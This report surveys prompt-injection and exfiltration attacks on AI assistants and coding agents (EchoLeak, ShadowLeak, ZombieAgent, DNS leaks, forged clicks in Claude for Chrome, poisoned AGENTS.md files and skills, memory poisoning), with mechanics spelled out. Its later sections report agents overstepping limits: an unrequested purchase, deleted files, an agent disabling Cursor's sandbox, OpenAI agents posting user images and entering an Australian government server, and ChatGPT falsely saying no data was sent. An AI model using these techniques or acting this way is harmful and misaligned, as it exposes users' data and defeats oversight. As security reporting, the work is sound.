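The success of the poisoning depended on how well the genuine documents answered the question, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. A mailbox with many messages about a project is therefore harder to poison on that subject than one with few, regardless of how much other mail they contain.

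This attacker knew a lot, though. He prepared each string for a particular question, but rewording the question usually reduced the success rate by less than ten percentage points. He also had access to the target's embedding model. Results varied widely when the researchers prepared strings on one model and tried them on another. Strings from the smallest Qwen model they tested worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine search by meaning with keyword search, or that re-sort the results before showing them to the language model. Companies use both methods, and either might have weakened the attack.

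EchoLeak worked without such strings because its email contained passages on subjects employees ask about, whereas the unprepared text in the experiment was unrelated to the questions. Aim Labs did not know which embedding model Copilot used, and it worked around this in a cruder way, by covering many subjects.

An assistant asked to summarise the morning's mail will read every message that arrived that morning, so a malicious email does not have to be selected over the others. People do ask assistants about their latest email, and products offer this as a scheduled task, although Chang and colleagues criticise earlier experiments for using such a request because it guarantees that the model sees the attack.

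### Being read is not the same as being obeyed

The same researchers then tested complete attacks, using real emails from an employee of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose correspondence became public. They generated ten questions the employee might ask, planted one email for each, and ran every test five times. The assistants used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and its smaller version.

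The assistants fetched the prepared emails in nearly every test, but how often they followed the instructions depended on the attacker's goal. A single agent running on GPT-4o ran the attacker's program for stealing the keys that give access to other computers in only 2% to 4% of runs. When the email asked it to send a phishing link to all of the user's contacts, it complied in more than 90% of runs. Sending mail was part of its normal work, while the program looked suspicious.

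When several agents divided the work, the share of runs in which GPT-4o executed the program rose to as much as 80%. The researchers suggest this happened because the agent that ran the code received the program from another agent and never saw the email it came from. The smaller model's vulnerability did not increase as much, so teams of agents are not necessarily more vulnerable than single agents. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products.

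### ShadowLeak: a request from OpenAI's own servers

EchoLeak depended on the employee's browser to load an image. A stricter list of permitted sites can block that, but many assistants can also open web pages themselves. *ShadowLeak*, by the security firm Radware, describes an attack on ChatGPT's deep research mode, which spends five to 30 minutes reading sources before it writes a report. Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, a week after EchoLeak became public.

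In one attack, a user had connected Gmail to ChatGPT and asked for a report on that day's mail. The attacker had sent the user an email with instructions hidden in tiny or white-on-white text. The instructions directed ChatGPT to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the mailbox, then look him up on what seemed to be a staff website. The attacker controlled that website, and the lookup required ChatGPT to put the employee's details in the web address, so making the request would send them to the attacker.

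The researchers had to revise the attack several times. The model recognised their first attempts as malicious and refused. It accepted later versions as legitimate, but searched online for the suspicious address instead of opening it. The researchers could read parts of its reasoning, which helped them see where the attack was failing. They named the browsing tool it should use and told it to keep trying if the page failed to load. Even then it sometimes left out the personal data. Finally, they told it to encode the data first, supposedly for security. This version succeeded every time, although Radware does not give the number of tests. Radware's explanation is that the part of the system that opened web pages then saw only a meaningless string.

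No image appeared on the user's screen, and the request came from OpenAI's servers rather than her computer, so her employer's network filters could not detect it. Radware also found no list restricting which sites the agent could open, although ChatGPT did restrict where the user's browser could load images from.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware tested only Gmail, but pointed out that an attacker could plant the same kind of text in a shared document, a calendar invitation or any other content that a connector passes to ChatGPT.

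### ZombieAgent: spelling with ready-made addresses

ShadowLeak worked because ChatGPT could add private data to a web address. OpenAI therefore restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it had found them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains how the firm got around this restriction within weeks.

The attacker's new email contained a complete web address for each letter and digit. To leak a name, ChatGPT opened the address for its first letter, then the one for its second, and so on. This didn't break the rule against altering addresses, because ChatGPT opened each one exactly as written. The attacker's server only had to record which addresses were requested. To keep the characters in the right order, the researchers supplied a different set of addresses for each position, so ten positions required 360 addresses, not counting those for spaces.

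This method is slow for stealing a long document but adequate for a password reset code. Radware also used it to collect email addresses from the victim's inbox. The attacker's server could then send the same email to those addresses, and any recipient who had connected ChatGPT to a mailbox could become the next victim. In another version, the user gave ChatGPT a file with instructions that ChatGPT stored in its memory, so the leak continued in later chats.

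Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025. The company that handles such reports for OpenAI reproduced the attack four days later, but OpenAI did not fix it until 16 December. For most of that time, the earlier repair offered little protection against someone who knew the method.

### Tenable's seven flaws

In November 2025, while ZombieAgent still worked, the security firm Tenable published seven flaws in ChatGPT. An attacker could combine them in different ways to steal a user's chat history and stored memories.

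Three of the attacks were ways to get instructions to the model. The attacker could leave instructions in a comment under a blog post and wait for a user to ask for a summary of the page. He could also set up a website that ChatGPT would find when it searched for an answer to an innocent question. This required no click from the user. Or he could send the victim a link that opened ChatGPT with a prompt filled in and submitted it automatically.

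OpenAI had a safeguard against the first two. A separate model with no access to the user's memories read web pages, so instructions on a page could not reach those memories directly. But this model's answer went back into the main conversation. Tenable planted text that made the model include new instructions in its answer, and ChatGPT followed them as part of the conversation. A bug in how ChatGPT displayed formatted text hid these instructions from the user.

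To get the data out, Tenable also spelled it letter by letter. ChatGPT displayed images and links only from addresses classed as safe, including those of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing uses its own addresses to forward people from search results to the sites they choose. Tenable got Bing to list one page for each letter, then used each page's forwarding address to stand for that letter. The seventh flaw let a web page write to ChatGPT's memory.

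OpenAI had fixed some of the flaws by then, but Tenable reported that several of its demonstrations still worked with GPT-5, the newest model at the time. ZombieAgent and Tenable's attack both used one-letter addresses to get past different checks, which suggests that the idea was not hard to think of.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a broader safeguard against leaks through web addresses. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the system tries to detect when a request would give a third party information the assistant learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for consent, or blocks the request and has the agent try another way.

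Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* proposes also barring the agent from visiting the same address twice in one session. This would make it harder to spell out private data through a series of addresses, since most words and numbers repeat characters, but a small amount could still escape. The blog also warns that OpenAI's developers may not apply the existing safeguard everywhere, because some may not know about it.

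### Exits that did not look like exits

ChatGPT can also write and run programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a container, a closed-off environment on OpenAI's servers that is not supposed to have internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that one kind of traffic could still leave the container.

The route was the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to find the numerical address for a website's name. If the name is unfamiliar, the request is passed between servers until it reaches the one responsible for that name, which the name's owner can run. If the owner of example.com runs that server, looking up "secret.example.com" sends him the word "secret", even if no one visits his website. The container blocked ordinary connections but allowed lookups, so a program running there could break up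 private text, put each piece into a name and look it up.

ChatGPT normally asks for approval before it sends data to an outside service. It didn't ask here, because the model treated the container as unable to send data out and did not classify the lookups as a transfer. In Check Point's demonstration, a user gave ChatGPT her laboratory results and described her symptoms. The attacker's server received her name and the model's medical assessment. When she asked whether her data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not.

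To start this attack, the victim had to paste a prompt from the internet, perhaps one that promised free premium features, or use a malicious custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that someone else had set up with instructions and files). Many people readily do both, but the attacker could not start the attack by email. Answers to the lookups could also carry commands back into the container, so the attacker could operate it remotely.

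OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem. OpenAI finished fixing it on 20 February 2026, more than a month before Check Point published.

In September 2026, Check Point described another way to leak data from ChatGPT, this time through an internal service that different accounts shared. The leak carried data from a victim's Gmail to another ChatGPT account. Checking requests to outside websites does little to stop this kind of leak, because the account that receives the data is inside ChatGPT.

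### Copilot, Grok and Gemini

Two later attacks on Microsoft's assistants are often confused with EchoLeak. One is Reprompt, which the security firm Varonis published in January 2026. It worked against Copilot Personal, the consumer product, but not against Microsoft 365 Copilot. The victim clicked on a genuine Microsoft link that contained a prompt, and Copilot ran the prompt in her session. Copilot's protection against leaks covered only its first attempt at a request, so the attacker told it to do everything twice. The attacker's server could then send further questions based on Copilot's earlier answers, so inspecting the original link would not have revealed what data he wanted. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis published.

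SearchLeak is a separate Copilot flaw from June 2026, a year after Microsoft published EchoLeak. EchoLeak's score of 9.3 and its May 2025 fix do not apply to SearchLeak.

xAI's Grok had a leak of its own. In August 2026, the security firm Adversa showed that an attacker could get at a user's chat history. An assistant does not need access to a mailbox for this to be harmful, since people tell chatbots about their health, their finances and their employers.

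The best-known case involving Google's Gemini is *Invitation Is All You Need*, an August 2025 study by Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair. They hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about her week, it read the title along with her real appointments. Google had tried to stop Gemini from using certain tools right after reading outside content. The researchers got around this by telling Gemini to wait until the user typed something like "thanks", so that it treated the action as a response to her. Among other things, they got it to open a web address containing information from her email.

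The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025. Before they published, Google added confirmation for sensitive actions, classifiers to detect planted instructions, and stricter handling of web addresses. These protections make the published attacks harder to repeat, but Google did not claim that they rule out new ones.

### What the repairs changed

The table compares seven of these cases. None of them is an incident: in each, researchers attacked test accounts.

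| Case and product | Way in | Data within reach | Way out | Clicks needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Whatever Copilot had loaded for the conversation | Image address, passed on by Teams | None | May 2025 |
| Calendar invitation, Gemini | Title of an invitation | Email and calendar | Web address opened on the user's device | None, but some versions needed a reply from the user | Several protections by August 2025 |
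| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT deep research | Email | Connected mailbox | Web address opened by OpenAI's servers | None | Early August 2025 |
| Tenable's flaws, ChatGPT | Web page, search result or link | Chat history and memories | Series of Bing addresses | None or one | Some by November 2025 |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | Email or file | Connected services, chats and memories | Series of ready-made addresses | None by email; otherwise the user had to share the file | 16 December 2025 |
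| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | Link with a prompt | The user's Copilot history and personal details | Requests to the attacker's server | One | January 2026 |
| DNS route, ChatGPT | Pasted prompt or custom GPT | Messages and files in the chat | Directory lookups | None, but the user had to paste the prompt or open the GPT | 20 February 2026 |

ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent are the clearest examples of a repair that blocked one way of leaking data but left another open. In both attacks, an email told ChatGPT to take data from the mailbox that received it. OpenAI's repair in August stopped ChatGPT from adding that data to a web address. ChatGPT still followed instructions in the attacker's email, however, and by late September the researchers had found a method that did not require adding data to an address.

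The other cases support this less firmly. Providers rarely publish the details of a repair, and some of them did more than block a route by which data could leave. Google's protections included classifiers for incoming text. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft began removing certain links and images from outside email before Copilot read it, and gave customers options to keep such email out of some answers. A model may also have become harder to deceive between attacks without an announcement.

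Blocking the ways data can leave is still worthwhile. Each repair stopped a working method of theft, and the later methods were often slower or needed more help from the victim. But blocking them doesn't stop an attacker from influencing what the assistant tells its user. OpenAI acknowledges this limit of Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts outgoing requests. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, quotes the company's warning that the setting "does not prevent prompt injections from appearing in the content ChatGPT processes".

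## What more can an attacker do when the assistant can click, run code and remember?

Blocking the ways data can leave an assistant protects secrets, but it doesn't stop an attacker who wants a payment made or a file deleted, because he needs only an assistant that can take those actions. In Chang and colleagues' Enron tests, for instance, GPT-4o sent a phishing link to the user's contacts, and the attack worked without anything coming back to the attacker.

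When an assistant can act, an attacker can use it to make lasting changes, such as altering a setting, storing a note or creating a new agent. The attack then continues after the user closes the conversation in which it began.

### Acting inside logged-in sessions

A browser agent can get around the browser's usual separation between websites through normal use. If a user has a shop open in one tab and her mail in another, the agent can read the first and click in the second, as she would, so an attacker who plants a sentence on the shop's page can cause the agent to act in her mailbox. The browser does not block this, because no script has crossed from one site to the other.

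According to Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude Chrome Extension*, researchers at the security firm Zenity Labs noted that Anthropic's Chrome extension (called both Claude for Chrome and Claude in Chrome) stays logged in at all times and that users can't turn this off. Claude can therefore act as the user in services such as Google Drive and Slack.

In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025), Willison repeated his expectation that the whole concept of a browser extension with an agent is "fatally flawed". He was commenting on Anthropic's announcement of an invitation-only preview, and he credited the company with devoting most of the announcement to the risks. The extension left beta a year later, and GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports that it is now available on all paid plans.

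### The forged click in Claude for Chrome

In 2026, security firms found several flaws in how the Claude Chrome extension decided whose instructions to accept. To exploit one of them, ShadowPrompt, an attacker only needed the user to visit a web page. The extension accepted instructions from any address under claude.ai, and one of those addresses had a cross-site scripting flaw that let attackers run their own code. Koi Security discovered ShadowPrompt, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.41, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn Claude Chrome extension could let hackers hijack online browsing*.

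In late April, LayerX reported a second flaw, ClaudeBleed. Any script running on the claude.ai page could send Claude commands, including a script put there by another extension, even one with no special permissions. Shrivastava reports in *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix* that the researchers used the flaw to share files from Google Drive, send mail, copy private code from GitHub, and have Claude summarise an inbox and then delete the traces. They also changed buttons and hid warnings on web pages so that risky actions looked safe to Claude.

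Anthropic told LayerX that it already knew of the problem. In May it restricted outside callers to nine fixed tasks stored in the extension. Three are practice exercises for new users, and three work in DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. The other three read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document with its comments. After this change, an attacker could no longer write Claude's instructions. But Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* points out that the fix did not limit who could request the tasks.

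In July, Manifold Security showed that another extension could still start any of the nine tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), Claude's extension watches the claude.ai page for a click on a particular button, reads a task number from the button and opens a side panel with that task loaded. An extension that can run scripts on the page can create such a button and simulate the click. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude's extension never checked the mark. Faking the click took six lines of code, and Manifold says that one more line in Claude's extension would have blocked it.

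By default, Claude showed an approval box that the user had to click before Claude read anything. If she had switched on "Act without asking", Claude ran the task immediately. Manifold scored the flaw's severity at 7.7 in the default mode and 9.6, which is critical, with that setting on. Anthropic has since renamed both modes, and the one with the approval box is now called "Manually approve", according to Hexnode.

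The approval box helps only if the user reads it. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* warns that people who grant permissions all day may stop looking at the details. The forged tasks also look harmless. In one, Claude finds promotional messages in Gmail and clicks their unsubscribe links, according to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*.

Manifold found a second weakness. If the side panel's address contained "skipPermissions=true", the panel opened in the mode that doesn't ask for approval. Only Claude's own extension could build that address, so an attacker would have needed another bug to use it.

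Manifold had reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It said the ClaudeBleed report already covered the cause of the forged click and remained open "pending a complete fix". It considered the second weakness harmless because the extension sets the address only for tasks that the user has told it to run unattended. Anthropic marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June, but The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and found both weaknesses still there. Anthropic had not publicly responded to the findings by 14 July.

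The attacker first has to get a malicious extension onto the user's computer, and an extension that can run scripts on claude.ai can already do harm on that page. The forged click also lets it make Claude start a task in the user's mailbox, but only a fixed one. The Hacker News describes no way for the extension to collect what Claude then reads. In principle, an attacker could do more by first sending the user an email containing instructions for Claude, because the forged click lets the attacker choose when Claude reads the mail.

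Checking the click would fix this bug, but Claude could still act with the user's authority on every site where she is signed in. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, argues that companies confuse the two problems and that two rounds of patches in 2026 did not reduce the companies' exposure.

### From the browser to the computer

In November 2026, *ThisBash Escape*, by Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, described how a browser extension could run programs on the user's computer through Claude. Claude's Dispatch feature lets people send work from a phone or a browser to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on their machine. Weizman found that an extension able to control claude.ai could also use Dispatch. His extension sent four prompts and clicked the "Allow" buttons itself. Claude did not immediately install an unfamiliar package, so the extension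 sent a reassurance in the user's name. Claude then installed the package, which opened the calculator as a harmless demonstration.

The browser and the desktop program can be on different machines. If an employee signs in to her personal Claude account on a work laptop, a malicious extension on her home computer can give commands to the laptop. Forever Security reported this on 14 May. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October. Weizman says that two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, allow the same attack.

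### Agents that employees build

ChatGPT also has a Workspace Agent Builder, which lets customers create their own agents. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reported a warning that attackers could take over the builder and create malicious agents, starting from a single phishing link.

An attacker who can create an agent writes its standing instructions, so he does not need to trick a model into treating his text as a command, as the sender of a planted email does. If the agent also has the employee's connections, it can use whatever she has linked to ChatGPT. And if it runs on a schedule or whenever mail arrives, as tasks in ChatGPT Work can, it could keep following his instructions long after she clicked the link.

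### Instruction files

Coding agents look for written instructions when they start work. IT Brew's *How to guide a coding agent* explains the most common format, a plain text file called AGENTS.md that developers put in a project's folder to tell agents how to build and test the software. Codex, Cursor, Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI read it. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md.

In an ordinary prompt injection, a model treats data as an instruction. An AGENTS.md file consists of instructions, so the agent is right to treat it as such. The danger is that someone other than the developer may have written them.

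On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a real attack on a customer's computer. A coding agent tried to install function-color, a package from a known malware campaign, after reading an instruction to do so in an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. Nobody knew how the file had got there. Forever Security says its software blocked the installation before any code ran.

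The file described in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) looked like a long set of engineering guidelines, with the attack in a section near the end. That section contained instructions for Codex to add a "project tools" server to its own settings. The server's entry included a command to install the package through launchctl, a macOS program for starting jobs, so that the installation would run outside Codex's control. The file also contained instructions to start a second Codex session with no approval prompts and no sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach.

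When Forever Security opened Codex in a folder with this file and gave it any task, Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts. Most tests used a harmless substitute that opened the calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, on an isolated virtual machine. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) attributes the high rate partly to the file's length and dull tone, since Codex refused a short request to install the package. The new settings applied to every project on the computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command.

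The researchers then wrote a CLAUDE.md file to see whether Claude Code was vulnerable too. The file asked Claude to save a small settings change, which it presented as the address of the company's internal gateway. Claude followed these instructions about half the time. Claude Code then sent its requests to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's, and each request contained the user's login token, which the researchers could use to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they also ran code on the machine during the same session.

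TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* attributes the token theft to the file on the customer's computer, but that file only tried to install the package, and the researchers added the theft themselves.

The Downloads folder matters because a website can put a file there without the user clicking anything, and can choose the file's name and contents. Operating systems won't run a program from the internet until the user approves it, but they don't apply this check to plain text. David reports that BleepingComputer tested the researchers' file in four browsers. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved it without asking, although they showed a download notification, while Brave asked first.

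The attack works only if someone starts an agent in the Downloads folder, and Codex obeys the file only if the user has worked there before. Forever Security nevertheless tells managers that nobody has to make a mistake for the attack to work. The firm says about half of its customers run a coding agent in that folder. Its customers are companies, so this doesn't mean that half of all developers do. The firm also sells protection against this kind of attack, and David could not check its figures independently.

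### A flaw or intended behaviour?

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because they built their agents to obey the instruction file in their folder. OpenAI took a similar position on an attack described in NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. NVIDIA's researchers wrote a malicious software library that detected when it was running inside Codex and then created an AGENTS.md file. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the developer's program and to leave this out of its summary of the changes. OpenAI concluded that the attack did not add significantly to the existing risk from a malicious library.

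OpenAI has a point, because such a library can already run code on the machine. But the instruction file also lets the attacker control what the agent tells the person who reviews its work. Some attacks don't need a malicious library at all. Prompt Security showed in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, that a harmless-looking AGENTS.md file could make an agent email internal data to an outsider.

Providers have fixed some attacks that use project files. Check Point Research found that a setting hidden in a project could make Claude Code run an attacker's command as soon as it opened the project, and that another file could start a malicious MCP server without warning the user. The developer had no chance to refuse in either case. ETN's Finnish report *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* says that both flaws have since been fixed.

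Providers are less willing to call an attack a flaw once the developer has agreed to trust a folder. In October 2026, Forever Security published attacks on the browsers built into five coding tools. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, an attacker could steal passwords and keys from anywhere on the disk if a developer clicked on a web page stored in a malicious project. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft rejected the firm's reports because the tools ask developers whether they trust a project. Weizman replied that the tools are unusable without that trust, so everyone clicks "Trust". Anthropic was inconsistent, rejecting Forever Security's report of 23 July but accepting one that Noma Security filed a day later. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October.

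A different flaw, in Cursor, shows how little a user can know when giving a single approval. A web page displayed a button labelled "Start setup" and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent asked to run the command, and the developer could approve it by pressing Enter once. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The attack did not work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October.

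OpenAI could keep instruction files and still require the user's approval before Codex changes its own settings, so the claim that there is nothing to patch goes too far, at least for Codex. Claude Code normally asks before making such a change. Forever Security also found it much harder to fool, although the two tests used different attacks and can't be compared directly.

### Skills

A skill is a folder of instructions an agent can use for a particular job, such as making presentations. According to ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy*, Anthropic developed the format and published it as an open standard in late 2025. The folder's main file, SKILL.md, explains the job, and the folder may also contain scripts for the agent to run. The agent at first sees only a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions when it decides it needs them. Most skills come from outside developers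 through online marketplaces, and users rarely read them closely.

*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would follow a malicious instruction inside an otherwise useful skill. Its 202 test cases, built from 23 skills, each paired a planted instruction with an ordinary task. The agents tested were Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, running models current around the end of 2025, such as Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

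Some of the planted instructions were plainly harmful. One, disguised as a security procedure, was to lock the user's documents with a random password, send the password to an outside server and delete the originals, as ransomware does. Others could be legitimate or harmful depending on the circumstances. One in a presentation skill was to back up every edited file to "our central server". The agent should comply if the user's company has such a server, but otherwise it would be sending documents to a stranger.

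The researchers therefore tested the ambiguous instructions under three conditions: with no guidance, with a company rule that allowed the action, and with a warning against it. With no guidance, agents carried out the instructions between 41% of the time (Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model) and 79% of the time (Gemini 3 Flash). These rates don't necessarily measure failures, because an agent that makes a backup as its skill directs has arguably done nothing wrong.

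On average across three models, the agents carried out 47% of the actions with no guidance and 26% when warned against them. A rule allowing the action should have raised the rate, but it fell slightly, to 43%. The models were poor at telling an authorised backup from a theft, even when they were given the answer.

The models differed much more on the plainly harmful instructions. In single attempts, Haiku 4.5 carried out 8.5% of them, Opus 4.5 16%, GPT-5.2 18% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini 68%. A real attacker can try more than once. When the researchers tried each instruction at five different places in the skill file, 39% of the instructions worked on GPT-5.2 at least once. That test used a smaller set of instructions, so the 39% and 18% figures are only roughly comparable.

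Hiding the harmful part in a script raised the attackers' success rate from 54% to 72% for ambiguous instructions and from 54% to 63% for plainly harmful ones, often because the agent ran the script without reading it. Adding a sentence to the skill's short description also raised the rate, by more than ten percentage points on average. The description goes into the agent's standing instructions before the user asks for anything.

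Schmotz and colleagues also had language models inspect the skills before use. These models approved between 88% and 99% of the clean skills and caught most of the tampered ones. But most of the models also rejected skills whose unusual instructions were explicitly allowed by a company rule. Defences that train a model to ignore instructions in data help little here, because a skill consists entirely of instructions.

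Newer models may resist these attacks better. But the attacks were simple and not tailored to any particular model, and the researchers expect that a determined attacker could do better.

### Memory

Many assistants save notes about the user, such as her job or how she likes her reports, and add them to the model's input in later conversations. If a planted email or web page gets the assistant to save a false note, the attacker's text returns to the model's input whenever the product loads that note. It appears there as a fact about the user, with no sign that it came from a stranger.

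Suppose an attacker sends a user an email that instructs her assistant to remember that her builder has a new bank account. Three weeks later, she asks the assistant to prepare a payment to the builder, and it fills in the attacker's account number. She may have deleted the email by then, and a filter that checks incoming mail would find nothing wrong with her request. Asking her to approve the payment helps only if she knows the correct number.

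*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory and Manifold's forged click among four kinds of attack on AI agents that research teams published within about ten days in July 2026. Earlier attacks also used memory. ZombieAgent, for example, stored instructions in ChatGPT's memory so that a leak continued in later chats. An instruction file can have the same lasting effect. Check Point Research, as reported by ETN, observed that an attacker has to get text into CLAUDE.md only once, because Claude Code reads the file at the start of every session.

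### The four surfaces compared

A careful user has a chance to refuse a malicious extension or skill because it has to be installed, but an attacker may only need to send an email to poison the assistant's memory.

| Surface | What the attacker must control first | What he gains | What the user could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser agent | A page the agent reads or, for the forged click, another extension that can run scripts on claude.ai | Actions on sites where she is signed in; for the forged click, nine fixed tasks | A side panel that opens by itself and, by default, an approval box |
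| Agent built in a workspace | A phishing link that an employee opens | An agent with his instructions and possibly her connections | An agent she did not create |
| Coding agent | An instruction file in a folder where the agent starts, or a skill she installs | Programs run on her computer, changed settings, stolen files or login tokens | A download notification, an unfamiliar file or a new entry in the agent's settings |
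| Memory | Any text that gets the assistant to save a note | Influence over later conversations, and repeated leaks if the assistant can send data out | A saved note she does not recognise, if she looks |

An attack may continue after the user removes the text that started it. Forever Security advises anyone who finds a planted instruction file to replace the login token, on the assumption that it has leaked, and to check the agent's settings for servers they did not add. If the agent has installed function-color, the firm advises treating the whole computer as compromised.

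## What happens when an agent exceeds its permission with no attacker involved?

In February 2025, OpenAI's browser agent Operator bought a dozen eggs that its user had only asked it to find, though nobody had planted an instruction to buy them. Operator was a product using access that a customer had given it. The best-known cases of 2026 involve agents that OpenAI was training or testing, which reached other people's websites and posted users' images online. Those agents ran under different restrictions, so their behaviour is weak evidence about products.

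### Products that did more than their users asked

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest eggs he could have delivered. Operator was signed in to his account at the grocery service Instacart, which had his credit card on file, and it placed an order for $31.43 including fees without asking him. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before buying anything, and the company acknowledged that this safeguard had failed. Instacart had no reason to refuse an order from a signed-in customer with a valid card.

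In July 2025, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI destroyed files it was supposed to move. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, had let it run commands on his computer and asked it to move the contents of one folder into a new one. The command to create the new folder failed, but Gemini continued as if it had worked. According to Gupta's reconstruction, each file it then moved overwrote the one before. He published the session log, in which Gemini wrote that it had lost his data.

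In December 2025, The Register reported that the built-in agent in Antigravity, Google's code editor, had wiped a user's entire D: drive after he asked it to clear a project's cache. He was using Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without asking first. Google said at the time that it was investigating, so the account is mainly the user's own.

Operator made a purchase that Fowler had not requested, while the two Google agents attempted the requested task but made serious mistakes. An approval prompt would have stopped the purchase. It might not have saved Gupta's files, and a backup would have helped him more, because he could have approved every command without noticing that the new folder didn't exist.

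Cases like these usually become public because a user writes about them, so the number of known cases is a poor measure of how often products exceed their permission.

### The 53 image postings

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed 53 instances in which its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* reports that the agents, which were working in OpenAI's research environment, had sent some training and evaluation data to outside services, including these images.

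The images came from accounts whose settings allowed OpenAI to train on their content. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* says these users had agreed to this. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that users have to turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" to keep OpenAI from training on their data, and some of those affected may never have looked at it. OpenAI doesn't train on data from business, enterprise and developer accounts unless an administrator has opted in.

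Before training, OpenAI removes account details from the data. A version of its Privacy Filter then removes names, contact details and account numbers. This makes it harder to trace an image to the person who uploaded it, but a face or a letter on a table in a photograph can still identify someone. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anonymised data may still contain personal details.

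Because the images were anonymised, OpenAI also cannot tell users who allowed training whether any of the images were theirs. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its "technical approach and privacy policy" prevent it from linking the images to the users who provided them.

OpenAI has not said what the images show, whether they include real people or when the agents posted them. According to PetaPixel, the company also declined to say how it had determined whether users provided the images. The Brussels Times points out that 53 could be the number of images or the number of users, who may each have uploaded several. OpenAI also has not said whether any outsider viewed the images. The links were unlisted, so a stranger was unlikely to come across an image, but the hosting services were open to the public.

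Hosting companies had removed most of the images by the time OpenAI disclosed the postings. OpenAI says the agents posted the images before it added safeguards in response to the Hugging Face attack. A ChatGPT bug had exposed some subscribers' payment details in March 2023, though The Brussels Times calls the postings the first known security incident at OpenAI to affect user data.

### The Australian Medicare portal

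In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal test gained access to non-public files on an Australian government server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, but OpenAI says June.

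The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, it also saw aggregate statistics that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed personal information, deleted anything or kept a way back in, and the Australian government also said it had not accessed personal information. KBIA quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the information "not particularly sensitive", and the government has since made it public.

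No patients appear to have been harmed, largely because the portal held no individual records. The government still had to close the portal and move the data to more secure systems.

OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August, but OpenAI did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, almost 12 weeks after the agent gained access. ITPro reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovering the access and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts". Services Australia's staff confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real, so anyone else who found it in the meantime could have used it too.

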